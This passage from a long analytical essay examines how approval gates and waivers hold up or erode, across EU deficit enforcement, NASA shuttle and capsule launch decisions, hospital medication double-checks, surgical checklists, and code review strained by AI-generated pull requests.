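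Knight deals with this by controlling for lasting differences between states, so that the estimate depends on how taxes change within a state when its rule changes. He also uses differences in how states amend their constitutions to predict which states adopt a rule. If the amendment procedure affects taxes only through the supermajority rule, this isolates the rule's effect. He finds that the rules significantly reduce taxes.

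The result fits what happened in Washington in 2009 and 2010. The assumption about amendment procedures is the most open to doubt, because states that let voters propose amendments may also let them vote down taxes directly. Comparing states also can't do much to settle whether a constitutional rule works better than a statutory one, because of the 16 states Mercier lists with some form of supermajority rule for taxes in 2010, only Washington had its rule in an ordinary law.

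## European Union deficit rules enforced by other governments

A German court could annul a German budget because the debt brake was in the country's constitution, but the European Union's deficit rules depend much more on what other governments are willing to do. The EU treaties require member states to keep annual deficits within 3 per cent of GDP (national output) and debts within 60 per cent. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, explain that countries sharing a currency can borrow heavily while others bear part of the cost. In 1997, mainly at Germany's urging, the members adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, which set deadlines for dealing with governments that exceeded the limits.

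### Two bodies must agree to act

Under the excessive deficit procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends each step. The Council, where ministers from the member governments sit, decides. These were the main steps in 2003:

1. The Council finds that a deficit is excessive and recommends that the government correct it by a deadline.
2. If the government does too little, the Council can declare that it has taken no effective action.
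3. The Council can then give formal notice, which sets out the deficit reduction it requires and a date.
4. If the government does not comply, the Council can demand a deposit that earns no interest. The deposit becomes a fine if the deficit lasts another two years.

Steps 2 to 4 each required two-thirds of the Council's weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned. Only euro countries voted on the notice and the sanctions.

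In the US Senate and in Washington State, supermajority rules made it harder for a majority to do what it wanted. The EU's two-thirds rule protected a government that had exceeded a limit, because countries with just over a third of the votes could block any punishment. The Commission could also block punishment by not recommending any.

### The votes of 25 November 2003

By autumn 2003 Germany and France both had deficits above 3 per cent. The Commission recommended that the Council declare that neither had done enough and give both formal notice. It also offered each an extra year, until 2005, to correct its deficit.

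The Council of the EU's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), the Danish version of the meeting's official record, lists the governments that voted for each text. The totals below use the voting weights of the time, which ranged from 2 for Luxembourg to 10 for each of the four largest countries. The totals are the same for the German and French cases.

| Text | Votes in favour | Votes needed | Votes available |
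|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that there was no effective action | 37 | 52 | 77 |
| Give formal notice | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Put the procedure on hold | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The third text put the procedures on hold as long as the two governments kept their own promises to get their deficits below 3 per cent by 2005. It won exactly the votes it needed. Belgium and Greece had voted to give notice, and when that failed, they voted for the third text. Each had five votes, so either could have stopped it.

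The Commission and the Council agreed on most of the economics. The Commission's growth forecast for France in 2003 had fallen from 1.1 per cent in spring to 0.1 per cent in autumn, and both accepted that correcting the deficits would take longer. The Commission wanted Germany to reduce its structural deficit by 0.8 per cent of GDP in 2004, and the Council asked for 0.6. They disagreed mainly about formal notice, the last step before sanctions. According to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, the German finance minister would accept many wordings but none that included a notice.

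Dutzler and Hable blame the failed votes on mutual support between the accused governments and those that expected to be accused next. The vote counts partly support this explanation. If neither Germany nor France could have voted in either case, the pause would have failed with 30 votes of 50, but the notice would also have failed, because it needed 34. If Italy had also been unable to vote, the notice would have passed with 30 votes of 40. According to the cable, the Italian government knew it could be in Germany's position a year later.

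Self-interest does not explain every vote, however. The Netherlands and Greece voted to give notice, and both came under the procedure themselves in 2004.

### An unlawful pause, then a looser rule

The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the court held that the Council had made no decision when the Commission's recommendations fell short of a two-thirds majority, so there was nothing to annul. But the court did annul the Council's conclusions where they replaced its earlier recommendations with promises from the two governments and extended their deadlines without a new recommendation from the Commission. The resulting pause resembled a waiver, but the rules allowed a pause only for governments that had complied.

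The ruling did not lead to sanctions. The Commission put off any new recommendations until the autumn (King 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*), and in December it decided that no further steps were needed against either country. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

In 2005 the governments loosened the Pact. The Council could now extend a deadline, on the Commission's recommendation, if a government had done what it was asked but an unexpected downturn had undone its efforts. Germany had argued in 2003 that it was in this position. The reform also gave governments six months instead of four to take effective action. Any year of falling output could now excuse a deficit above 3 per cent, whereas the old rule had generally required output to fall by at least 2 per cent.

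Changing this part of the Pact required a unanimous vote, but this gave the rule little protection because every government voting was also subject to the rule and might need leniency later. In Barbera and Jackson's theory, someone always opposes a change, but here the governments that had voted to give notice in 2003 accepted the looser rule two years later.

### Fines that stand unless a majority objects

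After the debt crisis that began in Greece, governments tried to make sanctions harder to block. Under reverse qualified majority voting, introduced in 2011, a fine the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments votes against it within ten days. A qualified majority is now at least 55 per cent of the governments voting, representing at least 65 per cent of their population.

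In 2003, countries with 30 of the 60 votes did not support giving notice. Under a reverse rule with the same two-thirds threshold, they would have needed 40 votes to block the notice, so it would have stood unless they gained ten more. Belgium and Greece together had ten votes and might have joined them, since both accepted the pause.

The 2011 rule covers only deposits and fines. The Council must still vote in the ordinary way to find that a government has taken no effective action. In a separate 2012 treaty, euro governments promised to support the Commission's recommendations on excessive deficits unless a qualified majority opposed them.

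The first real test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. This exposed each to a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. Both asked for leniency. The Commission recommended fines of zero, citing difficult economic conditions and both governments' reforms, and the Council agreed in August.

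This counts as a waiver, since the 2011 rules let the Commission recommend cancelling a fine. Reverse voting makes it harder for the Council to block a fine, but only if the Commission proposes one, so governments that want leniency can ask the Commission for it instead. Fines are also unattractive to use, as are the automatic cuts in the US pay-as-you-go law. A fine takes money from a government that is already short of it and adds to the deficit it is supposed to correct.

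No government is known to have paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The EU fined Spain almost €19 million in 2015, but that was for misreporting deficit figures.

### Counting compliance

The lack of fines does not mean that governments are keeping to the limits. In 2025, 11 of the 27 member states had deficits above the limit of 3 per cent of GDP, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026), which uses figures from the EU's statistics office. Twelve had debts above the limit of 60 per cent of GDP, and Greece had the highest at 146.1 per cent.

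A country with a deficit above 3 per cent has not necessarily broken the law. The *Compliance Tracker*, produced by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an independent advisory body, measures whether countries met the numerical rules and ignores any legal discretion to excuse them. It makes one exception, counting a country as compliant if its deficit exceeds 3 per cent by no more than half a percentage point and for only one year.

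The tracker also shows how often the standard for compliance has changed. Until 2024 a country with debt above 60 per cent of GDP had to reduce the excess by an average of one-twentieth a year, which meant about four percentage points a year for a country with debt of 140 per cent. Since 2025 the tracker has counted countries with debt above 90 per cent as compliant if their debt falls by only one point a year. A heavily indebted country can therefore go from non-compliant to compliant without reducing its debt any faster. The old requirement may well have been unrealistic, but a rise in compliance after 2024 would be poor evidence of greater discipline.

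The 2024 reform behind this change kept the 3 and 60 per cent limits. The main annual test became a ceiling on growth in government spending, and each country got its own spending path, normally over four years and at most seven. Germany received seven years, and the Council activated an escape clause for its defence spending at the same time, according to StratPost's *EU Council clears Germany’s defence spending plans*.

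### From one general escape clause to 19 national ones

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the EU activated the Pact's general escape clause, which let every member state depart from its normal budget path until the end of 2023. Governments elsewhere also set their limits aside. According to International Monetary Fund data, most countries with a deficit rule exceeded its limit in 2020.

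A national escape clause applies to one country at a time. Under the Council of the EU's *Coordinated activation of the National Escape Clause* (2025), a government can use it only if exceptional circumstances outside its control have a major impact on its public finances and the extra spending does not endanger fiscal sustainability over the medium term. The Council decided that the need for more defence spending after Russia's invasion of Ukraine met these conditions.

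It first activated the clause for 15 countries, according to PAP's *EU clears Poland, 14 other states to hike defence spending*. Germany, Austria and Spain followed, and Italy became the nineteenth in November 2026. The eight countries without it are Cyprus, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Countries that use the clause are not necessarily in financial trouble, since Denmark, Greece and Portugal all ran budget surpluses in 2025.

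The clause lets a country exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028. In 2026 the Commission extended it to measures that reduce dependence on fossil fuels, after a war in Iran raised energy prices. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* sets out the terms for Italy. Energy measures can account for at most 0.3 per cent of GDP a year and 0.6 per cent in total, within the 1.5 per cent limit. Only measures decided on after 28 February 2026 qualify, and Italy must report on them twice a year. After 2028 the exception continues only for military equipment ordered by then.

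Italy was already under the excessive deficit procedure when it applied to use the clause. The Council will take the extra spending into account when it judges whether Italy has acted effectively, so the clause also makes a finding against Italy less likely.

### Do escape clauses preserve the rules?

The best argument for escape clauses is that governments will exceed a limit in a severe crisis whether or not the rules allow it. In 2003 the Council had no lawful way to grant the pause it wanted, but it granted one anyway and lost in court. A written clause at least sets a cap, an end date and a duty to report.

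In July 2024, after the general escape clause ended, the Council found excessive deficits in seven countries, including France and Italy. Enforcement can also continue while a clause is in force. Finland was among the first 15 countries to use the escape clause for defence spending, but the Commission later called an excessive deficit procedure against it "justified", according to Parapolitika, a Greek news site.

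One argument that exceptions have become normal is that 2024 is the only year from 2020 to 2028 without either kind of clause in force. Even then, the Commission was relaxing its surveillance, according to criticism by the European Fiscal Board reported in Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. The defence clause is much narrower than the pandemic one, so the rules weren't suspended for all of the other eight years, but governments have had little experience of operating under them without an exception.

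The exception has also widened. In June 2025 Pieter Hasekamp, chair of the Fiscal Board, warned that defence flexibility must not become "a back door for broader fiscal loosening" (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*). A year later the Commission extended the flexibility to energy. Hasekamp had accepted the defence clause because it answered a clear emergency, but he found the case for energy less obvious (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*). Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, proudly called the addition an Italian battle (Il Tempo, *Ok Ue all’Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*).

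More than three months after the Commission proposed the energy flexibility, only Italy and Greece had applied to use it. Officials and analysts told Euractiv's *Crise énergétique* that other governments feared a bad reaction from bond markets. Lenders can charge a government more as soon as they doubt its finances, without a Council vote. This restraint comes from outside the EU's rules, though the rules may help lenders notice which governments depart from them.

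The harder problem is that higher defence spending is likely to outlast the clause. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects strong pressure from 2029 to cut other spending, especially on social protection, which is about 40 per cent of government expenditure in the EU. A country that permanently raised defence spending by 1.5 per cent of GDP would need almost four years to offset the increase if it improved its budget by 0.4 points a year. That rate is the tracker's minimum for countries on a four-year path that are still above its structural deficit limit.

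The Council can extend the clause if the Commission recommends it. Most of the governments that would vote on an extension are using the clause themselves.

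## Launch approvals and safety waivers at NASA

Managers of the space shuttle at NASA, the US space agency, granted safety waivers and were also responsible for the launch schedule. Governments that vote on EU penalties have a similar conflict of interest, because they may need leniency themselves a few years later. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and each accident killed seven astronauts. The investigations of both accidents examined NASA's approvals in detail.

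### How NASA approves a crewed launch

Before each shuttle launch, NASA held a flight readiness review, in which every part of the organisation certified that its work was ready. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes four levels of review.

| Level | Who certifies or decides |
|---|---|
| IV | Contractors certify in writing that the parts they supply are ready |
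| III | NASA's project managers at the space centres review those parts |
| II | The shuttle programme manager receives a certification for each element of the shuttle |
| I | The associate administrator for space flight chairs the final review, about two weeks before launch |

A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch and dealt with any new problems. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, and that office also signed the final document, the Certificate of Flight Readiness.

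NASA also kept a critical items list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. It rated a part Criticality 1 if it had no backup, and 1R if it had a backup but the failure of both would be disastrous. If a part fell short of the requirements and NASA could not redesign or replace it, the part needed a written waiver. Engineers analysed the danger, and managers then decided whether to accept it.

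Unlike a Byrd rule waiver, a NASA waiver could cover every later flight until somebody withdrew it, so the number of waivers still in force matters as well as the number granted.

### Challenger: six waivers and a telephone conference

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in memos in 1978 and 1979. In the second, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design.

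In 1980 NASA rated the shuttle's booster joint 1R, meaning that the second O-ring would hold if the first failed. According to the same entry on the critical items list, nobody could verify this once the motor pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. NASA changed the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982 and continued to fly the shuttle.

In July 1985, after engineers found that gas had eroded a backup O-ring, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a "launch constraint" on upcoming flights. He then waived it for six flights in a row. A handwritten note on the record reads "constraint can be lifted by project manager", according to a hearing transcript published by the Rogers Commission. The officials who ran the top two levels of review did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known, but the Commission found no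 mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of review papers for Challenger's last flight.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and they had no data from flights in such cold weather. At 5:45 pm they raised the problem with Marshall by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested informing higher levels of management. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, thought the engineers were only raising questions, and later confirmed that he had decided not to refer the matter upwards.

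A second conference call began at about 8:45 pm. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C). Its staff then left the call to confer, and its managers reversed the recommendation even though the engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. NASA launched Challenger the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later.

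The Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition. It considered it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Everyone had followed the formal steps of the readiness review, but nobody had raised the danger there.

### How a fault becomes acceptable

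Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, published on the tenth anniversary of the Challenger accident, that explained the accident as a "normalization of deviance". An unexpected fault appears, but the shuttle returns safely, so engineers work out how much of the fault the design can tolerate. When the fault recurs, they judge it against that new limit instead of the original requirement. They then treat each safe flight as evidence that the fault is acceptable.

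The O-rings fit this pattern closely. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch them. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, but the erosion did not come up in the final review before the next flight. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as tests and flights confirmed that it was occurring. For an approval gate, this kind of change is called a redefinition.

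A safe flight is only weak evidence that a fault is tolerable. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight. Even that calculation assumes that all the flights had similar conditions, and the forecast temperature for Challenger's launch was far lower than any the engineers had data for.

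Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Her critics put more weight on schedule pressure and individual managers' choices. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the Commission described a conflict between engineering data and management judgements. *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, published by the Online Ethics Center, is a Thiokol engineer's account of the evening before the launch.

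Vaughan's explanation works best for the years before the accident, when O-ring damage became familiar and waivers became routine. It works less well for the evening before the launch, because the engineers had recognised the cold as a new danger and put their advice in writing, and Thiokol's managers chose to overrule them. Years of flying with damaged rings probably made that choice easier, and schedule pressure gave the managers a reason to make it.

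### Columbia: 3,233 standing waivers

About 82 seconds into Columbia's last launch, foam from the external fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing. The damage let in hot gas during re-entry, and Columbia broke apart. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reports 5,396 entries on the critical items list, of which 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R. NASA had waivers in force for 3,233 of those, or 77 per cent. More than 36 per cent of the waivers, about 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years.

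The number of waivers partly reflected outdated and repeated entries, although the Board saw it as a sign that risk had grown. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that after the accident NASA cut its waivers for the whole shuttle from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of those it removed were for parts that no longer flew or that NASA had redesigned, and one type of problem could produce hundreds of separate waivers, so the 90 per cent drop in the count does not mean that risk fell by the same proportion.

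The clutter was still dangerous because managers could not easily see which waivers covered real hazards. NASA had also kept most of the waivers in force in 2003 during a similar clear-out after the Challenger accident. It had evidently reviewed its waivers carefully once and then not revisited many of them.

NASA's readiness reviews missed a warning about foam before Columbia's final flight. In 2002, foam hit a booster on a flight called STS-112. Managers approved the next flight, STS-113, by restating earlier arguments about foam, and they did not discuss the strike at the review for Columbia. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the Mission Management Team looked up the reasons for approving STS-113 and called them "lousy" in an email. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this as an admission that reviewers had rubber-stamped the reasons.

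Safety officials were poorly placed to object. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety staff who oversaw it. One official in Houston represented the space centre, the programme and headquarters on safety matters. His approval was supposed to be independent, but he was assessing his own activities.

When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing, managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The Board objected that managers should have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

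### An authority outside the programme

The Board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to waive technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a Board member quoted by Warwick.

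The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, was one model. The Navy started it two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Programme managers cannot loosen a requirement unless both the technical authority and a separate compliance body agree, and the Board found that they received few waivers.

The Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. It reported a failure probability of 2.9 per cent for launches with these checks, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the checks, because the rockets and customers may also have differed.

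In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the others. The Board agreed that independent safety officials should be able to stop a launch, though it did not consider the proposal a perfect solution.

NASA had received similar advice after Challenger, when the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office, but the programmes still funded much of the safety staff. Congress's auditors warned about this in 1990, and the Board found the same problem 13 years later.

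Reforms after a disaster can also be too hasty. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA may have been wrong to accept the Board's return-to-flight recommendations without first comparing them with the risks it was already tracking. An agency that has just lost a crew will find it hard to reject a proposed safeguard, even when spending the money elsewhere would reduce risk more.

### Two "no-go" votes in June 2006

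NASA gave technical authority to its chief engineer. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of the safety office, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121.

They were worried about ice-frost ramps, pieces of foam that keep ice from forming on brackets on the fuel tank. Engineers believed these ramps would shed no more than 0.2 pounds of foam but could not prove it. NASA had tried a new design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little foam. Senior managers therefore kept the old ramps, Spaceflight Now reported.

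Propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also objected. According to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), they called the risk "unacceptable" and thought a catastrophe could easily happen during the life of the programme. No shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

O'Connor and Scolese both voted "no-go", but in handwritten notes on the Certificate of Flight Readiness they added that they did not oppose the decision by NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, to proceed (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They reasoned that foam might destroy the shuttle, but the crew could wait in the space station for rescue. Griffin did not accept that the foam posed a "probable/catastrophic" threat (Harwood, 2006, *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*).

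This was a clear improvement on 1986, because the person who made the final decision knew about the objections and discussed them before he overruled them. O'Connor told reporters he had voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese thought everyone had been free to speak.

But the two officials could not stop the launch, or at least chose not to try. The certificate required their signatures, and they could sign it while voting against the flight. In practice, they could inform Griffin, but he had the final say. This arrangement protects against ignorance at the top, which was a large part of the problem in 1986, but it protects less against an administrator who hears the objections and wants to launch anyway.

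Griffin's decision was defensible, because the only new ramp available had done worse in testing and the crew had a refuge. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but one safe flight did not show that his estimate of the risk was better than his critics'.

### Bringing Starliner home empty

In 2024 NASA refused to put two astronauts at risk despite strong pressure to keep Boeing's Starliner programme on track. The capsule had carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station that June on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre before the crew regained control and docked.

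NASA had planned a stay of 8 to 14 days but kept Starliner at the station while engineers tested thrusters in space and on the ground. In September it sent the capsule back empty, according to NASA's timeline. Wilmore and Williams came home the following March in a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. That does not make the refusal a mistake, just as Discovery's safe return does not settle the argument about its foam. NASA refused even though doing so set back Boeing and its own plans, which is good evidence that a launch or return decision can still depend on what engineers find. However, refusing was easier than it would have been without an alternative, because Wilmore and Williams were already aboard the station and another capsule could bring them home.

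NASA's handling of the rest of the mission looks worse. In February 2026 it released a 311-page investigation, which concluded that NASA's desire for two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. The same day, NASA declared the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator after the flight, said NASA should have done so from the start. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule.

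NASA took about 20 months to classify the Starliner mishap correctly. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports a safety advisory panel's finding that many NASA staff were unsure during the flight how serious the problems were. Under-classifying an incident can weaken later approvals, because reviewers may treat a serious warning as a minor fault.

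### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission flew an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew. The heat shield came back with unexpected damage because gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The shield already made for the next mission, Artemis II, was even less able to let gas escape. Replacing it would have greatly delayed a programme already behind schedule, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. In 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to expose the shield to less heat.

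NASA also asked an independent team to review its work. Two members at first thought the shield was not good enough to fly. In an interview for *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, team member Hill said the depth of the testing and the openness of NASA's engineers won them over. He said the team reached every conclusion unanimously after arguing "sentence by sentence". Good evidence may have changed two minds, but a unanimous final report cannot show how strong any remaining doubts were.

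Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, wanted NASA to test the new path without a crew first, Scientific American reported. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that Isaacman held a half-day review with outside experts in January 2026 and then expressed "full confidence" in the shield. But Camarda, who attended, recalls in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final, and that he himself did not get to present his case. If that is right, the review served more to explain the decision than to test it.

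NASA flew the heat shield with a known flaw, as it had the O-rings. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, called the shield "a deviant heat shield" in an interview quoted by KEYT, though he supported the flight. Two important differences from the O-ring case are that NASA investigated the damage after one flight, identified a cause and changed the flight path to reduce the danger, and that the top official knew about the objections.

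Camarda's point about testing is still good, because Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026, carried a crew on the first flight to use that heat shield with the new reentry path. The decision to fly would become normalization of deviance if NASA treated a safe return as a reason to accept more damage next time.

### Refusals that nobody studies

In these cases, NASA's safeguards both weakened and were restored. After Challenger, NASA cleared out waivers and created a safety office, but by 2003 it had about twice as many waivers for critical systems as in 1986. After Columbia it cleared out waivers again, and by 2006 senior officials could record a "no-go" vote where the administrator would see it. The Starliner investigation found that programme goals were still overriding technical concerns two decades later. The reforms may have lost their effect by then, or they may never have reached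 a programme run largely by a contractor.

The evidence probably makes NASA's launch approval process look weaker than it was. Investigators interview witnesses and publish hundreds of pages after a disaster, but usually not after a review stops a launch and engineers fix the problem. Without a count of those refusals, nobody can say what share of dangerous flights the reviews prevented.

On 27 January 1986, the Mission Management Team called off that day's launch of Challenger because of high crosswinds. Hours later, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold.

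## Second-person checks in hospitals and software

Second-person checks on medicines and computer code are easier to study than NASA's reviews because people do them all day. The shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and nobody has counted how often the reviews stopped a dangerous flight. One children's hospital in Sydney gives about 1,800 doses of medicine a day, and researchers can stand beside the nurses and watch whether the second nurse really checks.

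The pressure on a ward also differs from the pressure before the Challenger launch, when managers wanted a particular flight to go ahead and refusing would have been conspicuous. Nurses have other patients waiting, and they can save time by checking less carefully and still signing, without anyone deciding to waive the rule.

### What nurses did when the rules required two of them

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the name of the drug or the amount in the syringe. A nurse who expects a particular answer is more likely to see it.

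*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of the Sydney hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

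| What the nurses did | Doses | Share of required checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was 93.5 per cent if any completed double-check counts, but 1 per cent if only the independent checks required by the policy count.

The required checks made little visible difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that a double-check lowered the odds of an error by 11 per cent. The plausible range was from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study also could not show whether independent checks work, because observers saw only 43 of them across all 5,140 doses, and seven of those 43 were on doses where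 double-checking was optional.

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416. Among the 1,577, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower with a second check. Nurses may pay more attention when they ask for a check because something worries them. But because they chose which doses to double-check, the difference may partly reflect the doses or the nurses rather than the check itself.

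Sydney may be an extreme case. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014), in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, found independent checks for 30 per cent of doses in a British children's hospital. There is little good evidence on whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

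### Does independence fix the problem?

Trials with planted errors test double-checking more directly. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) put pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a simulated case. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check, so double-checking helped, but two-thirds of the pairs told to do it still missed the errors.

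A later simulation by Westbrook's team, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), compared single checks with independent double checks. Double checks improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among early-career nurses, and took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) blames "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. She reports that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when alone.

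If that figure describes each nurse, loafing alone should not cancel the benefit of a second check. If a nurse working alone catches 60 per cent of errors and each member of a pair catches 54 per cent, the pair together would catch 79 per cent, provided their misses are unrelated. The newer nurses gained nothing from pairing, so they may have been missing the same errors as their partners.

### The surgical checklist

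The World Health Organization's surgical checklist applies a similar idea to a whole operating team. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, the planned procedure and the number of sponges. Eight hospitals around the world tried it in a study published in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation of the world health organisation surgical safety*, a later study of Madagascar. Complications fell by 36 per cent, according to *Surgical checklists*. Britain and Canada later made checklists mandatory.

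In 2014 Urbach and colleagues reported that Ontario's hospitals saw no significant fall in deaths or complications after introducing checklists, even though the hospitals reported high compliance. Ontario may have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a hospital in Chile, found that patients' odds of dying fell by almost 30 per cent, and suggests that checklists may help more where standards of care are lower.

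Supporters of the checklist put more weight on how hospitals introduce it. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, argue that it works only if surgical teams change how they behave, and that large rollouts have therefore had uneven results. They developed a twelve-part programme for South Carolina hospitals that volunteered to take part. Two of the researchers, Atul Gawande and Alex Haynes, had led the 2009 study.

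This reply is plausible, but it could excuse any failure if people judge the quality of a rollout by its results. A fair test needs someone to watch how teams use the checklist before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* used observations of operations and, as its title indicates, found that compliance fell short. That supports the idea that a completed form can hide a poor check, although it does not show that this happened in Ontario.

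Scotland's experience suggests a national rollout can work. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of all Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to it.

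### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which shows colleagues the exact edits. Many companies do not let the author merge the change into the main code until a second engineer has approved it. The reviewer looks for faults and also learns how the code works.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

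Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

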